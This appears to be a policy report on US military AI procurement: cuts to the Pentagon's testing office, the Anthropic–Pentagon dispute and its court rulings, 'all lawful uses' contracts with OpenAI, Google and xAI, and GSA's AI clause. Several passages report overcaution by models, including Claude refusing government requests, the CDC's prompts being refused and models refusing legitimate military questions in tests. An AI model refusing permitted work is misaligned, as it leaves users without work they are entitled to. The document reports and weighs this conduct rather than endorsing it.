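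Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts. The office had 82 civilians by the earlier count, so the higher figure may include contractors. POGO, a group that monitors government spending, reported that the office planned to oversee testing for 152 programs, down from 251 a year earlier.

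The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The review covers weapon systems in general and doesn't identify any language model that went into service untested.

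An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that nobody in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required. It says DOT&E has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. That is a critic's judgment, but the department's own developmental testing office, which examines systems while engineers are still building them, admits part of the problem. Its *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says the methods and tools for assessing AI are "still emerging".

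Testing continues. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* lists AI among the technologies whose performance in operations the office must be ready to assess, and says the office will keep working with the armed services and universities. The smaller office, with 46 people, can't run trials of every new model, so it could perhaps do the most good by setting standards and checking other people's tests.

### Field use as a test

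Defenders of the 30-day rule can reply that using a model is a way of evaluating it. In the January strategy, Hegseth said the department would measure success through "continuous field experimentation", with feedback in days and frequent updates. This argument has merit, because real use involves the true mix of launchers and buses, tired users and messy data, which a laboratory can only imitate. The 101st Airborne brigade that refused to let AI develop courses of action reported the AI's weakness at that task after a field exercise. Richard and colleagues also accept that some evidence, especially about gradual changes in an agent's behavior, can come only from systems in service.

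Field use reveals errors best when someone soon learns the right answer. If a chatbot gets a travel rule wrong, the finance office rejects the claim and the user can report the mistake. In targeting, an analyst who dismisses a correct alarm may never learn that it was correct, and nobody sees the launcher that the software failed to flag. Errors can also be hard to confirm after a strike, because the site may be in enemy territory and the evidence under rubble. An official inquiry can take many months, as it has for Minab.

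Measuring rare errors also takes many cases. To be 95 percent confident that a system picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 strikes, a force needs about 3,000 consecutive strikes that someone has checked and found correct. The Iran campaign included more than enough strikes, but checking them properly is difficult, and each new model makes at least some of the earlier evidence out of date.

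Usage and mission impact, the measures the strategy emphasizes, won't close this gap. People may use a tool heavily because it is quick, and a count of targets struck includes the mistaken ones. In an office trial, the person who tries the tool usually suffers the consequences of its errors, but in targeting those consequences can fall on people who never agreed to take part.

Field testing is safer after other tests. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends operational tests only for models that have already appeared reliable and controllable in developmental tests, starting with unclassified information. Richard and colleagues suggest specifying the conditions under which test evidence expires and making someone responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

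A headquarters could also run a new model beside the old one on live data, without acting on the new model's output, and compare both with what analysts later confirm. Staff would learn how the new model handles real conditions before its rankings affected a strike. Errors might show up within 30 days if they are common, but probably not if they are rare.

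## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a dispute over limits on use

A commander may decide from test results not to use a model for a task, but a vendor can also try to prohibit the task by contract. Anthropic did this with Claude, the language model used in Maven until 2026. The Pentagon tried to remove the last two limits, and the resulting dispute led to a government ban on the company, two lawsuits and the replacement of Claude across the department.

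### What the terms allowed

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, through the platforms of companies such as Palantir. These companies agreed to Anthropic's usage policy.

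That policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The policy always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

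Neither ban covers targeting as a whole. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., gives an example of autonomous use in which Claude identifies a military target, determines that the conditions for attacking it are met and launches the strike. In Maven, a person chooses the weapon and orders the strike. Using a language model to summarize detections for that person contributes to killing, but it isn't autonomous warfare in this sense. It is less clear whether the term "lethal autonomous warfare" would cover a system that showed an officer a hundred recommended strikes and one button to approve them all.

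The government version also had weaker technical safeguards.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains it to follow certain values and refuse some tasks | Anthropic also trains it to handle classified material that the commercial version may refuse |
| Monitoring | Software looks for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Software gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
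| Usage policy | Full restrictions | Fewer restrictions, with bans on the two uses |

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into this difference in 2025, when the commercial version it was using refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government on a solution. Government lawyers repeatedly cited the episode in court, although the CDC is a civilian agency and was not using the military's version.

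### An office platform starts the dispute

The department had accepted the two bans for more than a year. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the government approved Claude for Levels 4 and 5, which was high enough for GenAI.mil. In July the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

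That fall, the two sides began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The department said Anthropic would first have to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

Neither ban would affect someone drafting a performance review on GenAI.mil. The department wanted the same freedom with every model, wherever it ran, and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered a similar term for all AI contracts. Anthropic wanted its two exceptions to apply to every use of Claude. Sharing one model across many uses normally saves money, but here it made the contract harder to agree on. The disagreement began with an office assistant and eventually led to Claude's removal from the targeting platform as well.

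Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft terms from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. Amodei wrote that the company's testing and training gave it no confidence that Claude was safe for either use. Anthropic did not think Claude could yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. On surveillance, the company argued that when lawmakers wrote the existing laws, they did not anticipate what AI can do with large amounts of information about Americans.

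Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### From ultimatum to blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

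Amodei refused on February 26. He wrote that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted. He had already offered to help move the department to another vendor.

President Trump responded in a social media post at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the War Department. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including activity unrelated to defense. Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months. Claude was still in Maven when the Iran war began the following day.

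Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The letters announcing the designations reached Anthropic later that day.

The two statutes are similar but not identical, and the differences matter for the court decisions.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
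|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same first two acts, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| What the department can protect | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
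| Decision | Judge Lin struck down the designation on August 27 | The court upheld the designation on September 25 |

Both laws require the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that Congress passed the second law with the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE in mind. Anthropic knew of no earlier designation under that law.

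### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the first designation, Trump's government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government appealed the injunction.

But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court did agree to hear the case quickly.

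On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a chance to respond before the penalties took effect. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply-chain risk and that the law gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott the company. Michael wrote the official justification, a four-page memo, after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. Lin rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The lawyers Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) note that the final judgment vacated the designation, which ended its legal effect.

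The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the second statute does not require a hostile motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control".

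Under that reading, the majority found ample support for the designation. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the department to use Claude in a military operation abroad. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the department could not be sure Claude would work as the department needed.

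The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It considered the process fair because the department notified the company promptly and then let it respond. The statute permits delayed notice when there is an urgent national security need. Anthropic had argued that the need could not be urgent if the department planned to keep using Claude for six months.

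Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, which she read as a law against "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor would become a supply-chain risk whenever it was willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considered unreasonable. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

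The dissent is more persuasive on what worried Congress. Anthropic stated its restrictions openly and put them in a contract, whereas sabotage is usually concealed. The majority's reading fits the literal text better on one point, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary" and doesn't limit the law to foreign enemies. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so it is natural to read it as covering similar conduct.

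Because the two statutes are worded differently, both courts could be right about their own statutes. Their constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Considering the same few weeks of events, one court found that the government punished Anthropic for its criticism, and the other found that the government acted because of a contract term.

Neither court set a general rule on whether a vendor's limits bind a military. Judge Lin did not order the department to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms, and she wrote that it is free to choose its AI vendors. The D.C. Circuit did not bar vendors from setting limits or allow the department to ignore limits it has accepted. But its decision makes limits riskier for vendors, because a company that insists on one could now lose its other defense work as well as the contract under negotiation.

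On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The court had not decided on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse bases the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

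### What Anthropic could control on a classified network

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also mentioned possible backdoors and "drift", by which he meant that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic's evidence described a different process, in which the company trains a model and gives it to the department or a contractor. Cloud providers and the department then test it with prompts that imitate real work, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Once the department installs the model, it stays the same until someone replaces it. Anthropic can't log in, read the prompts, change the model or shut it down.

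Judge Lin found that the government had not rebutted this evidence and had backed away from its claim about access. Michael's further declaration in the D.C. Circuit listed ways Anthropic could affect its models after delivery and mentioned company engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the department could give those engineers access and that they would work under the department's supervision. On the public record, the claim that Anthropic had a remote off switch looks wrong.

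Anthropic acknowledges that it does influence the model before delivery, through training, and this is the stronger part of the government's case. A model trained to avoid certain tasks may refuse a legitimate one at a bad moment, without anyone at the company intervening. The D.C. Circuit's majority described the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, Katsas had asked the lawyers to set aside the idea of a real-time kill switch, because the department would still worry that "the model is unpredictable", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

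That worry applies to Claude's replacements too. The government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. An OpenAI model refused more of the *WARBENCH* scenarios than Claude did, so changing vendors doesn't remove the need to test for unwanted refusals. The department's remaining argument was about trust. It expected a company that openly wanted limits to build in more of them. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

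Anthropic had much less control over the two uses it had banned. The usage policy was only a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see what the department did with Claude. Training Claude to refuse would not have solved the problem, because whether a strike is autonomous depends on what happens after the model answers. The prompt might look identical whether the recommendation went to an officer for review or straight to a weapon. Surveillance raises a similar difficulty, since a model can't detect from one question about one person whether someone is asking the same question about millions of others.

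A vendor in this position depends on the customer's honesty and on what it hears from its partners. The disputed overseas operation is an example. An Anthropic executive commented on Claude's role in it to a company that supplies the military with software, and Michael later described the comment as questioning whether the use was proper. The public record doesn't show what the executive was concerned about. Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection. Michael himself wrote in a memo that the terms "clearly permitted" the use. The episode may have irritated commanders, but it is weak evidence that Claude would have failed them.

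Anthropic's main leverage was that it could refuse to supply the next model, which is a substantial threat to a department that wants new models within 30 days of release. It couldn't withdraw a model that the department had already installed.

### Who should set the limits

The department's case rests partly on democratic accountability. Unlike Anthropic's executives, the president and Congress are elected, and they decide what the military may do. The department therefore argues that a company's terms of service shouldn't be able to prohibit a lawful operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) adds the practical argument that a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses leaves the military unsure what it can do with a tool it depends on.

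Michael's account of the December 4 meeting shows why this bothered the department. He said Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to either ban. He described this as an approval role in military decisions. Anthropic denies ever asking for such a role and says it offered contract language disclaiming any veto over operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company wanted any control beyond the usage policy. Anthropic may have meant the exceptions as flexibility, but to a commander, a ban that the vendor can lift by phone is worse than a fixed one because it gives the vendor a decision to make during the operation.

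Anthropic argues that a supplier may decline to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe, and that it knows how its model fails better than the customer does. The company also says that, as far as it knows, the restrictions never obstructed a military mission.

Thayer accepts that a company can decline the government's business, and Anthropic accepts that the department can choose a different vendor. The two sides disagree about whether a company can remain a supplier while keeping a limit on use, and about how far the government can go when it doesn't get the terms it wants.

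The department has also said that it wants neither of the banned uses, according to Fox News (2026). If so, the bans would have changed little in the near term. They mattered more for later officials who might want those uses, because the department would have to renegotiate the bans first. Under an all-lawful-uses term, it could proceed without renegotiating.

The accountability argument is strong against a vendor that judges operations one at a time, but weaker against a limit in a written contract, which the government can read and reject before buying. Anthropic's expertise supports its position on autonomous weapons better than its position on surveillance. Its engineers know a good deal about how often Claude makes mistakes, but whether surveillance law protects Americans enough is a political question that Congress could decide for every vendor at once.

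The department chose to remove Claude from everything, although a compromise based on use was available. Anthropic argued that the department could have excluded Claude only from systems that might plausibly involve autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. An office could then have kept using it to write memos. This compromise would have required the department to sort its uses of the model, and the line would have been difficult to enforce on shared platforms.

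### The move to other models

In early March the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by about September 1. The migration was about 90 percent complete on September 10, and the work on Maven had already been moved.

The lawsuits had little effect on the result. Judge Lin ruled exactly six months after Hegseth announced the phase-out, when most of the work had probably already moved. The ruling cleared Anthropic of one designation but gave the department no reason to bring Claude back. The D.C. Circuit ruled two weeks after the 90 percent figure. Even if the full court reverses that decision, the department can still decline to buy Claude.

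Anthropic was replaceable because Palantir's software could work with other models and rival companies had agreed to let the military use theirs for any lawful purpose. Once Claude was gone, Maven continued to operate, and Anthropic's two restrictions no longer applied to anything on the platform. Nobody has publicly identified a military operation that the restrictions prevented.

A limit that only one supplier insists on therefore controls the use of that supplier's product but does little to control what the customer does. Anthropic kept Claude from being used under terms the company rejected, which by its own account cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If every company with a comparable model had insisted on the same two bans, the department would have had to accept them, build its own model or try to compel a company to cooperate. A law would bind the department more firmly,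 because "all lawful uses" excludes whatever Congress prohibits.

Rejecting Anthropic's limits caused the department some difficulty. It spent more than six months replacing a model that Hegseth had praised, and at the start of a war it used a product from a company it had just declared a security risk. The government has also remained interested in Anthropic's newest work. In April the company announced Mythos, a more capable model, for defensive cybersecurity, and White House officials held talks with Amodei that Anthropic called productive. News reports cited in Judge Lin's ruling said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. Anthropic's bargaining power seems to depend on having a model that the government can't get elsewhere, but other companies could already supply models for the office and targeting work that Claude used to do.

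## OpenAI, Google and xAI: contracts that allow all lawful uses

Anthropic's main rivals accepted the condition it refused. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of April 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Google had all agreed to let the military use their models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." The agreements seem to differ in important ways, but only OpenAI has published any of its contract.

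### The order and the missing clause

In a Department of War memo on January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's acquisition office to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by July 8). He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

The department does not appear to have published a standard lawful-use clause. Soon after the memo, a law firm's note on LexBlog described the language as "not yet publicly released." On October 20 the department issued contract templates for buying language models, but *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes them as a way to carry out President Trump's order that AI be truthful and ideologically neutral. Contracting officers may have a lawful-use clause that the public hasn't seen.

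The known wording varies. OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes," Google's reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose," and the department's May announcement of eight classified-network agreements refers to "lawful operational use." These differences suggest the department negotiated with each company separately.

### What a single permission covers

An all-lawful-uses term covers every lawful use in a mixed deployment with a single permission, so the contract doesn't restrict capability spillover. If a headquarters starts using a model for performance reviews and six months later uses it to rank possible targets, it doesn't have to ask the vendor again, and the vendor may never find out.

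The remaining limits are the law, the department's own policies and the model's behavior. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that no statute prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a department directive, which the department can change without Congress. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

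A model's refusals don't depend on the department's policies, but they are a crude limit when many offices share the model. A model trained not to help with an unlawful strike may also refuse to help a military lawyer investigate one.

The purposes of the underlying contracts are nearly as broad as the permission for all lawful uses. In July 2025, CDAO (2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet sued to obtain, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making," in areas from logistics to warfighting. Google moved from unclassified to classified work through an amendment to its existing $200 million contract,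 according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026).

### What is public about each agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is the best source on the company's terms and includes excerpts from the contract. Most of what is known about Google's classified agreement comes from an unnamed person who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) and Android Authority (2026) relayed that account, and Axios confirmed the lawful-use term with its own source. xAI made a deal in February, but little else about it is public.

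| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Company statement, contract excerpts and redacted documents | Press reports | Press reports |
| Permission | "All lawful purposes" | Reportedly "any lawful government purpose" | Reportedly any lawful purpose |
| Limits on use | Conditional limits on autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions; a firmer limit on domestic surveillance | Google can reportedly recommend limits but not impose them | Not public |
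| Where the model runs | Classified cloud only, not on devices in the field | Classified networks | Classified networks |
| Who controls safeguards | OpenAI | Google reportedly adjusts them at the government's request | Not public |
| Whether staff can see use | OpenAI says it can verify that the department respects the limits | Not public | Not public |
| After a breach | OpenAI can terminate the contract | Not public | Not public |

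Even OpenAI's column may be out of date. Warren asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms in May matched those it published in February, and whether all eight companies in the May announcement had the same terms. According to Warren, the department had told Congress nothing about the contracts' substance except that they allow all lawful operational use.

### Whether OpenAI's limits bind

OpenAI reportedly completed its agreement on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the deal "definitely rushed." The company announced three red lines, under which the military would not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

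The contract excerpts are weaker than the announcement. They bar the department from using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control," so the ban has no effect where human control is not already required. The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise applies only to decisions that already need a human's approval. These provisions still help OpenAI, because a violation of the department's own policy would also breach the contract. But they add no new prohibition, and they would allow a system that ranks targets for an officer to approve.

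The first version of the surveillance limit also mostly restated existing law. On March 2 the two sides added a stronger one, which bars the department from intentionally using the model for domestic surveillance of Americans, even with personal data bought from companies. Warren writes that the department regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information, so this limit could prohibit a use that the department might otherwise consider legal. OpenAI says the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

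The new language covers "deliberate" tracking, so it may not apply to information about Americans that analysts collect while looking for someone else. It also opens with "consistent with applicable laws," so a government lawyer could argue that it still allows lawful monitoring. Even so, it is the clearest known limit on use in any of the three companies' agreements.

OpenAI also says that its contract requires its technology to meet today's rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons even if the government later relaxes them. Howard and Versweyveld, who run a legal technology company, questioned whether a contract can do that in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026). The published excerpts give OpenAI only partial support. They cite the directive on autonomous weapons with its date, January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence that limits the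 use of autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. If a future secretary dropped a requirement for human control, the department could argue that the limit had disappeared with it. OpenAI's position is stronger if an unpublished part of the contract fixes the date.

The company relies heavily on cloud-only deployment to keep its model out of fully autonomous weapons, which it argues would need a model running on "edge devices," such as a computer inside a drone. Cloud-only deployment does make some autonomous weapons impractical, but a model in a data center could still choose targets and send them to connected weapons with no person in between.

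Cloud deployment may help more with monitoring. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude on classified networks. OpenAI says it will run and update classifiers, which are programs that look for prohibited requests, and that employees with security clearances will be involved. The Intercept found that the February 27 amendment allows company engineers to work in "warfighting support settings," including combatant commands. An engineer inside a command could learn things a classifier would miss, such as whether officers really review the model's recommendations. But that engineer would also be there to help the command use the model and might be reluctant to report a customer.

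The amendment has a section called "System Oversight," which the government redacted completely. It could contain strong inspection rights or hardly any.

If the department broke the terms, OpenAI says it could terminate the contract, "as with any contract." It doesn't say how quickly it could cut off access or who would decide whether a breach had occurred.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

The department has also tried to influence how the model behaves. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for "OpenAI Mission Models" designed for national security, with "minimal refusal rates."

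It is disputed whether OpenAI agreed to this. The government released the document in response to a request that excluded drafts, and another document shows that both sides signed a contract update with the same version number as the released one on February 6. A government lawyer confirmed that the released document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording, which the department had proposed, and that the signed agreement doesn't include it. The Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains the phrase. When The Intercept published its account in September, the government had promised to release the correct version but had not done so.

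The request was clearly made, but it may have a harmless explanation. Tests by FitzGerald and colleagues showed that ordinary models refuse many legitimate military questions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, however, suspects that the phrase means "little or no safeguards." The document doesn't list the requests that the model should stop refusing, so readers can't tell from it which interpretation is right.

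### Google, xAI and earlier policies

Google's reported terms give it less control than OpenAI's. Under an all-lawful-uses contract, a vendor can limit how its model is used mainly through the model's safeguards. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards, but Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. A Google spokesperson said the company still believed that AI should not be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight." If the press accounts are right, that position doesn't restrict the department.

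None of the Google or xAI documents that The Intercept obtained has an oversight section like OpenAI's. That is weak evidence that the companies have no oversight rights, because the government had not yet released either company's agreement for classified networks. Neither company answered The Intercept's questions about its contracts.

Google can still refuse to build a particular weapon. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. But declining a project doesn't limit how the department can use a model that Google has already licensed to it. Under the reported terms, the department could lawfully use Gemini to help plan an attack by a swarm that another company built.

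Google and OpenAI used to prohibit much of this work. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. In 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to offer AI for surveillance or for technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. That pledge would have been hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Injuring people is not Gemini's principal purpose, but the word "implementation" might have covered a copy installed for targeting.

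Employees have lost influence too. Staff protests pushed Google out of Project Maven in 2018. In 2026, the company went ahead with its classified agreement even though close to 600 employees had signed a letter against it, Fortune reported.

### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use to buy goods and services. On March 6, 2026, a week after Trump banned Anthropic from the government, GSA proposed an AI clause that resembled Hegseth's order. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required vendors to grant an irrevocable license, for the length of the contract, to use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose."

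The AI also could not refuse a request on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies," although the vendor did not have to retrain the model or change its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A vendor would therefore have had to remove a separate filter that enforced its usage policy, but could have kept the refusals it had trained into the model. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because vendors also enforce their policies through training.

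Another provision limited employees' access to government data to what was strictly necessary to run the system or respond to incidents. This would protect confidential records but make it harder for a vendor to discover misuse. The clause would have overridden any other contract terms related to AI, including commercial licenses, according to a second law firm's note on LexBlog.

After strong objections from industry, GSA published a revision on June 17 and accepted comments until August 3 (GSA, 2026). *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell, compares the two versions. The revision limited the license to the purposes and scope of work in the particular contract or order. PSC, an association of government contractors, welcomed that change but asked for others (PSC, 2026).

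Under the March draft, for example, an agency that pays benefits could have bought a chatbot to explain them and later used it to look for fraud suspects without needing the vendor's agreement. Under the June version, the second use would probably have required a new or amended order. That order would have had to describe the new use in writing, and the vendor could have objected before it began.

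GSA issued the final clause at the end of September. It took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation," which works as binding policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The formal rulemaking will include another round of public comment. GSA planned to add the clause to its main multi-vendor contracts on November 6.

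The final clause still overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click, according to a law firm's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will's account of the changes since June includes none to the license, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the narrower version survived. The government can now suspend its use of a language model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems. A vendor must report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's safeguards.

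The public argument has mostly been about political bias. GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles," and vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that are accurate and objective. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, considered this a better balance but warned that an official might still use the wording to "force the hand of a vendor" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

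The June license shows that the government can buy AI for stated purposes and still keep vendors' policies from interfering. The Pentagon would gain less from the same wording, because a contract to improve "military decision making" already covers nearly everything a headquarters does. A scope limit would work only if each order named a specific use, such as drafting personnel reports, and the department would have to write a new order whenever staff found another use.

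### The case for the contracts

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael arguing that "you can't put the rules and the policies of the United States military" under the control of one private company. Some critics of the contracts share part of this concern. Khlaaf told The Intercept that it was worrying to let companies make wartime decisions that are "ultimately state obligations," including decisions about guardrails.

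The case for allowing all lawful uses is stronger when a department uses AI for both office work and targeting. GenAI.mil and Maven both use several companies' models. If each vendor had its own list of prohibited uses, planners would need to know which model they were using and what its maker allowed. A single legal standard applies to every model and stays the same when the department changes vendors.

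A company that accepts the standard can also keep some influence by working with the customer. All four 2025 agreements call for the companies to forecast risks, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and take part in simulated crises with its staff. OpenAI says it asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI lab. Khlaaf sees a conflict of interest in asking companies to assess the dangers of their own products. But their engineers know the models well, so the Pentagon has reason to listen to them as long as it also has independent testers.

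OpenAI's contract is easier to defend than Google's reported one. If elected officials decide what is permitted and the company keeps control of its safeguards, each can limit the other. Much of that balance disappears if the government can have the safeguards changed on request.

### The case against

The standard depends on what is lawful, which people dispute even in the most serious cases. In her letter, Warren calls the war with Iran illegal. The administration evidently disagreed, since it used AI in that war under contracts limited to lawful purposes. When a customer and a vendor read the law differently, the customer acts on its own reading first, and a court may consider the question much later or never.

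Secrecy makes such a disagreement hard to resolve. The lawfulness of an attack can depend on what commanders knew and how much civilian harm they expected. Outsiders rarely see that information, and a vendor may not either. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether Claude had been used in the strike on the school in Minab, he said he did not know. Anthropic could not have enforced a lawful-use term in that case because it lacked the facts.

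These problems are small for office work, where a Marine paid the wrong amount can appeal. In targeting, the people most affected by a violation are in another country and have little chance of bringing a complaint.

Congress could write limits into law, but Axios reported in April that it was far from doing so. The democratic argument for these contracts would be more convincing if Congress could read them. In July a senator was still asking for the text. The Intercept had to sue for documents, and both parties now say that at least one of those it received was never the final agreement.

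## Microsoft and Israel's defense ministry: a vendor that cut off one unit

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for one unit of Israel's defense ministry, while other parts of the ministry kept theirs. This was a narrower step than ending a whole agreement, which OpenAI says it could do with the Pentagon over a breach. The Guardian, as quoted by Common Dreams (2025), called Microsoft's action the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began.

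### What the ministry bought

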